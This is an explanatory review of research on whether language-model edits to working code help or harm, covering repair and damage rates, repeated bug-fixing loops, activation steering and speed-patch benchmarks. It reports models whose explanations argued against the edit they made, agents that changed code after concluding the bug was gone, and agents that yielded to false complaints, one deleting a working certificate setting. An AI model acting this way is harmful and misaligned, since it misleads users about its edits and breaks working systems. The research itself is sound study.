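# Do language models' edits to working code improve it? Evidence on constants, control logic, modular structure and validation

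## What an edit is and how its effect is measured

Large language models are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and can write computer programs on request. Programmers first used them mostly to write new code, but much of the work now is changing code that already runs, such as fixing a bug, making a program faster, retuning its settings or reorganising it. The *incumbent program* is the working version before such a change, and an *edit* is any proposed change to it, from one number to a full rewrite. An edit can improve the incumbent, make no difference or break it, and it is often hard to tell which by reading the edit.

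### Three edits to a thermostat

One example is a small program that controls a heater. Once a minute, its main loop passes `next_state` the last ten temperature readings, the target temperature and the heater's current state, and `next_state` returns the new state.

```python
BAND = 0.5  # degrees Celsius

def average(readings):
    return sum(readings) / len(readings)

def next_state(readings, target, heater_on):
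    error = target - average(readings)
    if abs(error) > BAND:
        return error > 0
    return heater_on
```

The heater turns on when the room is more than half a degree below the target and off when it is more than half a degree above. In between, the heater stays as it is, which keeps it from switching on and off all day.

A model asked to improve this code might lower `BAND` from 0.5 to 0.1 to hold the room closer to the target. It would, but the heater would also switch far more often, and its relay would wear out sooner. The model might instead shorten the condition to `error > BAND`, because the heater is only needed when the room is cold. The function could then never switch the heater off once it was on. Or the model might rewrite the code as one function with a running average, which avoids adding up ten numbers every minute. If that average starts at zero, then after every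 restart the program will compute a near-freezing temperature for a warm room and heat it until enough readings have come in.

All three edits come with a sensible reason, but sensible reasons are easy to produce. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) records a case in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, was looking for bugs in a C++ program. It changed a length from `l - k + 1` to `l - k` and explained the mistake it had found. On the next pass, given only the new version, it found a mistake there too and changed the line back.

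### Structure and parameters

The first thermostat edit changes a number, and the other two change the logic. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, write this split as *p* = *s*(*θ*). Here *p* is the program, *s* is its *structure* (the form of its logic), and *θ* is the list of its *parameters* (the numerical values in that structure). For the thermostat, *θ* has a single entry, 0.5. They studied *evolutionary coding agents*, in which a language model repeatedly edits programs and an automatic procedure selects which ones to keep. They sorted the edits into nine types, ranging from hyperparameter tuning, which can be a single changed number, to architectural changes, such as replacing a 14-sided polygon in a geometric construction with two concentric heptagons. Many edits fell under more than one type, so a single edit often changes both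 structure and parameters.

Whether an edit counts as a parameter change also depends on how the program is written. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) mechanically extracted the parameters of a working script that trains a small language model. They collected every top-level assignment of a literal value to a name in capitals, which gave 14 constants. Several are learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Changing another, `DEPTH`, alters the network a good deal, but it counts as a parameter because the script's logic stays the same.

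The split matters in practice because *classical optimizers* can adjust the parameters *θ* without a language model but cannot rewrite *s*. These optimizers are numerical search methods such as Bayesian optimization and CMA-ES.

### Proposal, evaluation, acceptance

Most systems that edit programs automatically run a loop with three steps. The model receives the current program (the *incumbent*), perhaps with a record of earlier attempts, and proposes an edit. An *evaluator* runs the edited program and returns a score or a pass/fail result. An *acceptance rule* then determines whether the edited program replaces the incumbent. The simplest rule is to keep the edit if the score went up and discard it otherwise.

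AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding agent, works this way, except that it maintains a population of programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its evaluator as deterministic code that runs each program and assigns it a number. Other acceptance rules combine several checks. Gao, Zhou and colleagues built a robot-control agent (*Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, 2026) in which a change to the agent's own tools or workflow must pass static checks (which inspect code without running it), regression tests and the official evaluator.

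A loop like this can work despite many bad proposals because, as long as the evaluator is right, each one wastes only a single run and does no lasting harm. Fortune (2026) reported that when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent work for two days on training a small language model, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a success rate below 3%.

The evaluator's output can also go back to the model. *Validation feedback* is any information from running or checking an edited program that helps to accept, reject or revise the edit. In *SAFEdit* (2026), a verifier reports specific problems to the editing model for up to three rounds. On average, 51.2% of tasks passed their tests at the first attempt and 68.6% passed after the revisions.

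An acceptance rule applies to an edit that already exists, but a system can also decide beforehand whether to ask for a revision. Zhang (2026) stresses this distinction in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*. Deciding beforehand can save the computation needed to generate a revision, but the system has less information on which to base the decision.

Without an evaluator, every proposed edit replaces the current code, whether or not it is an improvement. Wang-Lin and colleagues studied a loop of this kind, in which the model has no tests and no memory of earlier versions, and keeps reviewing the code until it reports no more bugs. They note that this can happen when a user approves changes without looking, or when one agent delegates work to another.

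### Four meanings of "improve"

Even with an evaluator, "improve" can mean that a program passes more tests, earns a higher score, runs faster, or stays easy to change. The thermostat edits show that a program can do well on one of these measures and still work badly. A test suite that only tries cold rooms will pass the heater that never switches off. A score based on average distance from the target temperature favors the 0.1 band but leaves out the effect on the relay. The running average is quicker, but it overheats the house.

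*Validating LLM-Modernized Scientific Software Through Differential Fault Injection* (2026) concerns GAMESS, a chemistry package with decades of Fortran code. An LLM agent converts old files to a newer style, and the package's standard validation suite runs after every change. A pass shows that the new code is correct for the inputs and conditions in that suite, but it generally doesn't show how the code behaves when part of its internal state is wrong. The researchers therefore put identical faults into the old and new versions and compared the results.

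Speed and ease of change can conflict. In *SysLLMatic* (2025), an LLM-based system for making software faster, optimizations such as loop unrolling and parallelism sped up the code but made its control structures denser, which may make it harder to understand and maintain. Researchers have also measured ease of change less than other kinds of improvement. Most evaluations of LLM-written code have looked at whether it passes tests, a focus that Kravchuk-Kirilyuk, Graciolli and Amin (2025) criticize in *The Modular Imperative*.

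A higher score may not mean a better program. Scores can vary between runs of the same program, so a small gain may be luck. A loop that tries hundreds of edits and keeps whatever scores best may also produce a program that suits the evaluator without performing the task any better. The usual remedy is a *held-out test*, which plays no part in choosing the edits. Pelleriti and colleagues used held-out tests on programming-contest problems, running the contest's private tests on programs that agents had developed against public scores. On one problem, the agent ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while another agent, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606.

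### The break-even condition

For a pass/fail evaluator, two probabilities describe an editor's effect. The *repair rate*, α, is the probability that one edit makes an incorrect program correct, and the *damage rate*, β, is the probability that one edit makes a correct program incorrect. Wang-Lin and colleagues use these symbols. Zhang calls the two rates recovery and harm, and Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls them correction and corruption.

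Suppose a share *p* of some collection of programs is already correct, and a model makes one edit to each, with nothing to check the results. Among the incorrect programs, a share 1 − *p* of the whole, a fraction α becomes correct. Among the correct ones a fraction β breaks. The expected new share is

*p*′ = *p* + (1 − *p*)α − *p*β

and so the edit raises the share only if

(1 − *p*)α > *p*β.

A hypothetical editor with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05 repairs half of the broken programs it is given and breaks one in twenty of the working ones.

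| Share already correct (*p*) | Gain, (1 − *p*)α | Loss, *p*β | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.025 | +0.225 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.0375 | +0.0875 |
| 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.045 | +0.005 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.0475 | −0.0225 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.0495 | −0.0445 |

The editor is the same in every row, but it barely helps at *p* = 0.9 and does harm at 0.95, because as *p* rises there is less to repair and more to break. For a single incumbent, *p* is the probability that it is correct. That probability is usually high for a program that people rely on every day, which makes working code hard to improve.

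Reitich rewrites the condition as α > β × *p*/(1 − *p*). The multiplier *p*/(1 − *p*) is 3 at *p* = 0.75 and 19 at *p* = 0.95. Since α cannot exceed 1, a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, makes a collection with *p* = 0.95 worse overall, however good the repairs are. When Reitich had Llama 3.2, a small open model, revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them, or 7.8%. If that rate carried over to a collection that was 95% correct, the revision would make the collection worse even if it fixed every faulty program.

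Zhang's measurements show the same effect, though on questions and answers instead of code. When Llama-3.1-8B revised its answers to school mathematics problems, it corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones. Llama-3.1-70B, revising its answers to yes/no questions about a text, also corrected 35.0% but spoiled only 5.4%. Despite its lower rate of spoiled answers, the 70B model lost 1.1 points of accuracy, because about 89% of its answers were right to begin with. The 8B model started with about 17% right and gained 25.5 points.

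Repeating the unchecked edit does not solve this problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models what happens if both rates stay constant from round to round, and its predicted curve closely fitted five rounds of self-correction across eight models. In the notation used here, the share of correct answers approaches α/(α + β) wherever it starts, which is also the break-even value of *p*. For the editor in the table, this is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, so repeated edits move both a half-correct collection and a 99% correct one towards 91%. The paper also treats the ideal case of a perfect verifier, which always keeps correct answers. The damage rate is then zero and the share climbs towards 100%. An acceptance rule is meant to approximate that case with an imperfect evaluator.

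Both rates depend on the whole set-up, not just the model. When Reitich gave Llama 3.2 the same 357 working programs along with helper material from a second model, it broke 100 of them, up from 28. The repair rate may also fall as *p* rises, if the remaining errors are harder to fix. Among three models in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate, at 94%, corrected only 16.7% of its own errors, while the weaker two corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. Three models are weak evidence for a trend, but at *p* = 0.94 and a repair rate of 16.7%, edits would do more harm than good if the damage rate exceeded about 1.1%.

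### Modules

Lowering β therefore matters a lot when the code already works, and the way a program is divided up may help. A *module* is a part of a program that has a defined interface and that a programmer can change and test without changing the rest. In the thermostat, `average` is a very small module. It takes a list and returns a number, and `next_state` depends on nothing else about it. A *monolithic program* has no such interfaces between the jobs it does, and the single-function rewrite of the thermostat is closer to monolithic than the original.

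Modules could help a language model edit safely for three reasons. The model needs only the module and the interfaces around it, so it has less code to read and keep consistent. A mistake has fewer places to spread to. And each module can have its own tests, which may catch a fault that a test of the whole program would miss or fail to locate. Kravchuk-Kirilyuk and colleagues list similar benefits for human programmers, but the idea that they carry over to models is a hypothesis.

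Modular structure does not reliably help, either. Its benefits depend on the model keeping its edits within module boundaries, and in the same authors' trials with a to-do application of about 100 lines, a model asked to change one module edited all four files in one of two runs. They also had a model port a modular and a monolithic version of a small web dashboard to React, a framework for building web interfaces, and expected the modular version to go more smoothly. Instead, the monolithic version ported cleanly at the first attempt, while the modular one picked up several bugs, the last of which took five more prompts to fix. This was a single small comparison, and the authors suggest that the modular version's divisions may have clashed with the ones React imposes.

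## Repeated bug fixing of programs that already work

Repair and damage rates are easiest to measure in a loop with no evaluator, because every edit the model proposes takes effect. Wang-Lin and colleagues ran such a loop on 20 random problems from CodeContests+, a collection of programming-contest problems with extended test suites. For each problem, they took 40 C++ programs that people had submitted, some correct and some incorrect. Their median length was about 40 lines. A program counted as correct if it passed all its hidden tests, 23 on average, within a time limit.

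The model was given no tests, no record of earlier versions and no problem statement. Its prompt contained only the program and a warning that it "may or may not contain bugs", so the model had to infer the program's purpose from the code alone.

The researchers tested two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with two edit formats. In the *search/replace* format, the model reasoned briefly, picked the single most important bug, and wrote the lines to find and their replacements. In the *whole-file* format, it printed the complete corrected program. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. At temperature 0 the same input should produce the same output, so they stopped a run when a program appeared a second time. At temperature 0.7 they allowed up to 100 rounds.

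### Damage and repair per round

The table gives the rates of breaking and repairing programs at temperature 0. Every kind of run yields both rates, because the model can break a program that starts out correct and later repair it. The last column gives the share of programs that would be correct after many iterations of the loop at each pair of rates.

| Model and edit format | Starting programs | Repair rate α | Damage rate β | α/(α + β) |
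|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, search/replace | correct | 0.041 | 0.424 | 9% |
| Qwen, search/replace | incorrect | 0.004 | 0.440 | 1% |
| Gemini, search/replace | correct | 0.062 | 0.293 | 17% |
| Gemini, search/replace | incorrect | 0.023 | 0.261 | 8% |
| Qwen, whole-file | correct | 0.016 | 0.099 | 14% |
| Qwen, whole-file | incorrect | 0.019 | 0.063 | 23% |
| Gemini, whole-file | correct | 0.040 | 0.165 | 20% |
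| Gemini, whole-file | incorrect | 0.101 | 0.073 | 58% |

In seven of the eight rows, the rate of breaking working programs exceeded the rate of repairing broken ones. In the worst well-measured case, Qwen made search/replace edits to programs that started out correct, breaking 42.4% of the working programs it received and repairing 4.1% of the broken ones. The next row's break rate is 44.0%, but its standard error is 9.9 percentage points, probably because those runs rarely produced a correct program for Qwen to break.

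The exception is when Gemini rewrote whole files that started out incorrect. It repaired 10.1% and broke 7.3%, a difference of less than two standard errors, so this is weak evidence that the loop helped.

Nearly all the rates were lower at temperature 0.7, and the whole-file rates all fell below 2%. Part of this drop is probably because these runs could last up to 100 rounds, and rounds in which the model changed nothing would lower the averages. Search/replace edits still broke between 19% and 39% of working programs per round. Even the low whole-file rates add up over many rounds. Gemini's whole-file damage rate for programs that started correct was 1.5%, and without repairs, 100 rounds at that rate would leave 22% of those programs intact.

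### The long-run share

Suppose that α and β are the same in every round, and that a share *p*ₜ of the programs is correct after round *t*. The one-edit formula behind the break-even condition then becomes

*p*ₜ₊₁ = α + (1 − α − β)*p*ₜ.

The share stops moving when *p*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ. Solving for that value gives

*p*\* = α/(α + β).

Subtracting *p*\* from both sides of the first equation shows how fast the share gets there:

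*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*\* = (1 − α − β)(*p*ₜ − *p*\*).

Each round multiplies the distance between the share of correct programs and *p*\* by 1 − α − β. For Qwen's worst pair, *p*\* is 0.041/0.465, or about 9%, and the multiplier is 0.535. A collection that starts fully correct would fall to 58% correct after one round, 35% after two and 13% after five.

Constant rates fitted Yang and colleagues' five rounds of self-corrected answers well, but here they are only an approximation. The rates in the table change with the starting point. Qwen's search/replace repair rate was ten times higher in runs that began with correct programs (0.041 against 0.004). One likely reason is that a program the model has just broken may be a single edit away from working, while a contestant's wrong submission may rest on a wrong idea. Programs also differ in how easily a model breaks them. The fragile ones break first, so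 the damage rate among the rest should then fall. At temperature 0, a run that reaches a program the model leaves unchanged stays there, whatever the average rates are. The 9% compares the two rates on one scale, but it would be a poor forecast for any particular collection.

### Cycles of undone and redone changes

At temperature 0, once a program recurs, the run repeats the same sequence forever. Wang-Lin and colleagues call a repeating sequence of two or more programs a *cycle*, and a program that the loop leaves unchanged a *fixed point*. A run can reach a fixed point even when the model still reports a bug. In one run, Gemini reported that a `break` statement was in the wrong place, then replaced the lines with identical ones. In other runs, the edit was meant to replace lines that did not exist in the program, so nothing changed.

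The explanations for cycling edits can also be unreliable. When Gemini alternated a length between `l - k + 1` and `l - k`, the explanation in each round gave reasons against the expression the edit then inserted. A user who read only the explanation would have approved the opposite of the actual edit.

Some cycles contained both correct and incorrect programs. If a cycle has one of each, the code works after every other round, so whether the user gets a working program depends on when the loop stops.

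### Small edits and whole-file rewrites

In these experiments, search/replace edits damaged correct programs more often than whole-file edits did, even though they leave most of the program alone. Qwen's damage rate on programs that started correct was 0.424 with search/replace edits and 0.099 with whole-file edits, and Gemini's was 0.293 and 0.165. Search/replace runs also fell into cycles more often, had longer cycles and took more rounds to settle.

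Wang-Lin and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested directly. First, a rewrite lets the model keep the whole program's logic consistent, whereas a search/replace edit may need a matching change elsewhere that has to wait for a later round. Second, a model often encodes only one of the many correct ways to write a given program. It can produce that version when it rewrites the file, but when it patches the file, it has to work within somebody else's version and may mistake unfamiliar code for wrong code.

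The researchers ruled out one explanation for the difference in cycles and run length, which was that the search/replace prompt asked for some reasoning before the edit and the whole-file prompt did not. The difference remained when they added the reasoning to the whole-file format. The search/replace prompt also limited the model to one bug per round, which the researchers think probably explains the longer runs and cycles. A search/replace format that allowed several coordinated changes at once might do less harm.

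### An internal direction for "buggy"

Both models kept reporting bugs in correct programs, and Wang-Lin and colleagues looked inside Qwen for the cause. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer a long list of numbers, its *activations*, represents the text so far. The researchers first asked Qwen, in a separate prompt, to answer with a single letter: Y if a program contained a bug and N if it was correct. They collected the programs for which Qwen gave Y a probability above 0.9, and those for which it gave N a probability above 0.9. Then they averaged the activations over each group and took the difference:

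*v* = (mean activations for Y programs) − (mean activations for N programs).

The result, *v*, is a direction in activation space. The researchers sorted the programs by whether Qwen had labeled them buggy, so *v* tracks that label, whether or not it is correct.

From about the 19th layer, a program's position along this direction separated the two groups almost perfectly, even for programs that the researchers hadn't used to compute the direction. Between layers 19 and 22, the direction was no closer to the difference between the output letters Y and N than a random direction would be, which suggests that it didn't simply encode the letter Qwen was about to print. Adding it to the activations also changed how many issues Qwen counted in a separate task.

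The researchers then *steered* Qwen by adding a multiple γ of *v* to its activations at layer 22 while it fixed bugs. With γ = −0.5, Qwen stopped editing altogether, so every correct program stayed correct and none of the incorrect ones were repaired. With γ = +0.5, the loop ran for slightly more rounds, but many runs ended early because Qwen asked to replace lines that the program did not contain. In a small demonstration, Qwen corrected a program that printed "Hello, Word!" when it was not steered, but described the misspelled string as correct with γ = −0.7. In another, with γ = +0.7, it said that a working "Hello, World!" program "is correct and contains a bug".

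Negative steering stopped real repairs as well as false ones because both begin with the model reporting a bug. Lowering the activations along *v* makes all such reports less likely without helping the model distinguish real bugs from imagined ones. Both α and β drop to zero, so the collection stays the same. By the break-even condition, this is better than unsteered bug fixing if the collection is mostly correct and worse if it is mostly broken.

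Prompts can cause a similar trade-off in much stronger systems. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave coding agents 200 real bug reports for which the code already contained the fix. The agents could run the code, but across five recent models, they still changed it in 35% to 65% of cases. The researchers then told two of the models to reproduce the bug first and change nothing if it was gone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 80.5% of cases, up from 65.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 88.5%, up from 60.5%. But when an earlier patch had fixed the bug only partly or wrongly, the same instruction made the agents more likely to leave it unfixed. Sonnet made no change in 81.3% of these cases, up from 70.7%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 93.6%, up from 77.3%.

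The trade-off was milder than with steering, since the instruction did not noticeably lower the agents' success on unfixed bugs. Permission to make no changes had its own effect. When the prompt told Sonnet to reproduce the bug but did not mention this option, Sonnet recognised that the bug was gone about as often as when the prompt did mention it (79.5% of runs against 81.0%), but left the code alone in only 65.5% of runs. An agent can therefore edit working code even after correctly concluding that the bug no longer exists.

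### Seeing a bug and writing a fix

In a bug-fixing loop, damage usually takes two errors. The model reports a bug in a correct program, and then it writes an edit that breaks something. The damage rate is the product of the two probabilities:

β = P(reports a bug, given a correct program) × P(edit breaks it, given that report).

The repair rate is a product of the same form, but for incorrect programs and successful edits. Wang-Lin and colleagues report only the products. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, measured the factors separately. Six recent models, each from a different company, reviewed 1,036 short Python and Java programs, of which 424 were labeled "correct". This time the prompt included the written requirement. Farrag asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, and ran the fixes against each task's tests.

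The reviewers wrongly rejected 16.0% of the programs labelled correct, and Farrag could extract 406 fixes from these rejections. Of these, 335 passed the tests, 50 failed and 21 did not run, so 17.5% did detectable harm. When reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed, but only 85.1% did on the two strongest test suites, so the weaker suites probably missed some bad fixes.

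The damage rate is about 2.8% (16.0% × 17.5%). The reviewers rejected 99.2% of the buggy programs, for a repair rate of about 92%. At these rates, applying every proposed fix would improve a collection as long as less than about 97% of it was already correct. For Qwen's worst pair in the bug-fixing loop, that limit was 9%. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most. Farrag's reviewers were newer models, knew what each program should do, and made only one pass.

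Farrag searched for inputs that would break the "correct" programs and found defects in 79 that had passed an earlier check of their labels. A reviewer who rejected one of these was right, and the proposed fix may have been a real improvement. With the defective programs excluded, the reviewers wrongly rejected only 5.9% of the rest, but 28.9% of the fixes for the wrongly rejected programs did harm (35 of 121), so the damage rate was about 1.7%. The reviewers therefore reported false bugs less often than the first figures suggest, but their fixes for those bugs did harm more often. The 28.9% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 14% to 44%.

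Farrag replicated a study by Jin and Chen, whose models rejected 60.7% of correct programs on average when asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag's reviewers rejected 20.3% under the same scoring. In the original evaluator, the released test code for one of the three benchmarks defined its checks but never called them, so any function that loaded without an error passed, including 252 buggy ones.

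Asking for a fix also makes false bug reports somewhat more common. When Farrag asked only for a verdict, the reviewers rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct, about 5 percentage points less than when asked for a fix. They accepted about the same small share of buggy programs in both cases.

### Stronger models and larger tasks

Wang-Lin and colleagues tested two small models on single files of fewer than 200 lines, with no description of the task. A frontier model working as an agent usually has a bug report, the rest of the codebase and the ability to run tests. Any of these could lower the damage rate, but a larger codebase also has more places where an edit can break something. The experiment cannot show the net effect.

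The rate at which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct breaks working code is not fixed. In *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026), the model revised short Python functions once, without test results. It broke none of 135 correct programs and repaired 97 of 135 incorrect ones. The 135 were five attempts at each of 27 functions, so the sample is narrow. The correct programs were also revisions from an earlier part of the study, which fits the idea that models do better with code close to what they would write themselves. The larger Qwen2.5-14B repaired 126 of the incorrect programs but broke 10 of the correct ones.

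When models review computer hardware designs, they give only a verdict, so mistaken bug reports can be measured separately from edits. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of hardware modules, with one correct and one buggy module in each pair. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but those eleven rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. Claude Haiku 5.5 was among the best, rejecting 1.8%. In Farrag's review experiment, the same model rejected 18.6% of the programs labelled correct, so a low rate on one task and prompt may not carry over to another.

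Stronger models seem to report fewer false bugs. Farrag compared two pairs of related models. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labelled correct, compared with 18.6% for Haiku, and Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, compared with 18.4% for Qwen 3.8 Flash. But OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra with permission to execute code, rejected 26 of 143 programs labelled correct (18.2%). It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that. Those runs could show that the fix worked but not that the original was broken. Some of the 26 rejected programs may have had hidden defects.

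Measuring how often stronger models repair or break programs requires replacing the original program with the reviewer's version. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which reviewed solutions to 116 recent contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code. The percentages of repaired and broken drafts are calculated from the paper's counts.

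| Writer | Reviewer | Incorrect drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken | Share correct before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | 91.4% → 82.8% |

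The damage rates are far below those of the small models but still high enough to matter when most drafts are correct. Claude broke only 3% of its correct drafts, but that was enough to cancel out its repairs. Its 30% repair rate is very rough because only ten of its drafts were incorrect.

Xiang and colleagues also read some of the edits. In the harmful ones, GPT-5.5 tended to throw away a working approach. For one problem, it replaced a working sorted list with a heap, another data structure, and the new program failed. The helpful edits more often kept the draft's structure and repaired one detail. This is compatible with the finding that whole-file edits did less damage than search/replace edits, because edit format doesn't determine the size of the change. All of these reviewers printed a complete program, which can differ from the draft by only one line.

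Outside contest problems, the pressure to find a fault can come from a person or a document. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 14 recent models on 365 tasks in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. In each task, an agent had correct, verified work and then received a false complaint about it. The agent had evidence that the work was correct but could not access the facts that would settle whether the complaint was true. The agents damaged the work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 48.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement security certificate was available but still deleted the working certificate setting, which took a website's secure connection offline.

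A rule that required new, checkable evidence before an agent undid verified work reduced the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%, averaged over two models in four agent programs. But every complaint in the experiment was false, so the experiment did not measure how many justified repairs the rule would also have prevented.

When there is a real bug to fix, needless edits are less of a problem. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 6,728 successful patches by 18 frontier models for reported bugs in Python projects. They reverted each block of changed code separately and reran the tests, counting the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On average, 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' own patches for the same bugs. But with additional checks of program behaviour,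 the agents did worse than the developers by 4.5 points. Of the agents' unneeded blocks that the researchers probed, 89% changed the program's behaviour on some input, for example by raising an error where the program had not raised one before.

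## Patches meant to make real software faster

A programmer who asks for faster code usually has a program that already works, so the repair rate does not apply, and an edit that breaks the program only makes it worse. A speed patch can also pass every test but leave the running time unchanged or make it longer. Even a patch with no measurable effect on speed adds code to maintain, and slowdowns too small to notice can build up over many patches.

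### Separating a speedup from noise

A program takes a slightly different time on every run, partly because other software competes for the processor. Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Opt*, dealt with this by timing each function over and over. They first ran it until its times settled. Then they took 5 to 12 measurements, each the median of repeated calls, and did the same in several fresh containers (isolated copies of the software environment). From these they calculated a 90% confidence interval for the average time, and divided its width by the average to get a relative uncertainty. A patch's effect counted only if

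|percentage change in running time| ≥ 2 × the largest relative uncertainty.

The uncertainties covered the old and the new code, both within containers and between them. If the largest is 5%, a patch has to change the running time by at least 10% to count, which excludes a real gain of 6%.

The size of the effect is the *improvement factor*. Each task has several workloads, such as small and large inputs, and for workload *i* the ratio is

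*r*ᵢ = old running time / new running time.

The *n* workloads that pass the noise test combine into a harmonic mean:

*H* = *n* / (1/*r*₁ + … + 1/*r*ₙ).

Since 1/*r*ᵢ is the new time as a share of the old time, *H* is 1 divided by the average share. A patch that cuts one workload to two-thirds of its old time and another to one-third has an average share of one-half, so *H* = 2. The improvement factor is then the ordinary average of *H* over the *m* tasks with a clear speedup or slowdown:

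improvement factor = (*H*₁ + … + *H*ₘ) / *m*.

A value above 1 means faster code and below 1 means slower code. The average leaves out every task with no detectable effect, and large speedups dominate it. If one task becomes twice as fast and another half as fast, the average is 1.25, which looks like an improvement.

### Optimizing Python libraries

SWE-Opt has 102 tasks from pandas, scikit-learn and xarray, three Python data libraries. Each task starts from a change that the library's maintainers accepted, labeled as a performance improvement and mentioned in the release notes. Sarıkayak and colleagues restored the code to its state before that change and asked a model to speed it up without changing its behavior. They told the model which function was slow and under what conditions. The median task involved a library of 197,000 lines, and the accepted patch changed about 40 lines in three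 files.

In the main set-up, the model received the files that the developers had changed and wrote one patch without running anything. Three models also worked as agents that could explore the library and run commands for up to 50 steps but could not see the performance tests. GPT-5.2 dates from 2025 and the other models from the first half of 2026, so later models may well do better. The counts below are out of 102 tasks and come from the published percentages. The damage rate is the share of applied patches that failed the library's tests.

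| Model | Patch applied | Passed tests | Damage rate | Detectable effect on speed | Improvement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 81 | 16% | 4 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | 74 | 20% | 2 | 6.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 95 | 51 | 46% | 13 | 1.27 |
| GLM-5.1 | 99 | 57 | 42% | 4 | 1.16 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 46 | 24 | 48% | 5 | 1.14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31 | 19 | 39% | 4 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5.2, agent | 92 | 87 | 5% | 15 | 1.18 |
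| Claude Sonnet 4.6, agent | 98 | 86 | 12% | 15 | 25.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, agent | 102 | 96 | 6% | 18 | 1.29 |
| Developers | – | – | – | 95 | 15.48 |

When models were given the relevant files and one attempt, between 18.6% and 79.4% of their patches passed the tests. Kimi had the lowest pass rate, but most of its failures left the program unchanged because 71 of its 102 patches could not be applied.

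GPT-5.2 had the highest pass rate, but only 4 of its 81 working patches detectably changed the running time. Those four had an average speedup factor of 0.69, and a patch with that factor takes about 45% longer to run than the original code. Four tasks are too few to show that GPT-5.2 generally slows programs down, and when it worked as an agent, its average factor was 1.18 over 15 tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced rare but large gains. One of its patches sped up an xarray function that builds sliding windows over data and can keep only some of them, such as every second or third. The old code applied this spacing more than once, and Claude removed the repetition. The speedup grew with the input and reached about 100 times on the largest workloads, so a benchmark with only small inputs would have missed most of it. When run as an agent, Claude had a higher average speedup than the developers,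 but its average covers 15 tasks, compared with 95 for the developers.

These counts also shift with the set-up. When a keyword search chose the files for the prompt, fewer of Claude's patches passed the tests (55.9% against 72.5%), but 13 rather than 2 had a detectable effect on speed. Small differences between models in the table therefore mean little.

The agents broke code far less often than the single-attempt models, presumably because they could run it, but at most 18 of their 102 patches had a detectable effect. Finding a speedup was harder for them than preserving behavior. Developers succeeded on 95 of the tasks, so a speedup was available in nearly every one. Their general success rate can't be inferred from this result, because SWE-Opt includes only accepted optimizations and its workloads are designed to trigger them.

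### Models against the original developers

Yi, Gay and Leitner (2025) made a similar comparison in Java in *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?* They searched more than 3,000 code changes and kept 65 optimizations from four projects: Kafka, Netty, Presto and RoaringBitmap. Each came with a benchmark that the developers had written to demonstrate the gain. Java compiles code while it runs, so they ran each program through ten one-second warm-up rounds before 50 measured ones. They kept a task only if they could reproduce the developers' gain with a statistical test.

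The models, all from 2025, were o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1. Each received the relevant files and, in some cases, the benchmark's code, a description of the performance problem, or both. If a patch failed to compile or failed a test, the model received the error and could try again a few times. About half of the first attempts passed, and 57% to 67% passed after retries.

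The table gives average speedups for the two models with published results for each task, when given both the benchmark and the description. It covers the 44 tasks for which at least one of them produced a working patch under some prompt. A missing patch counts as no change. The averages are geometric means, so a doubling and a halving of speed cancel out.

| Project | Developers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
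|---|---|---|---|
| Kafka | 7.27 | 6.49 | 4.32 |
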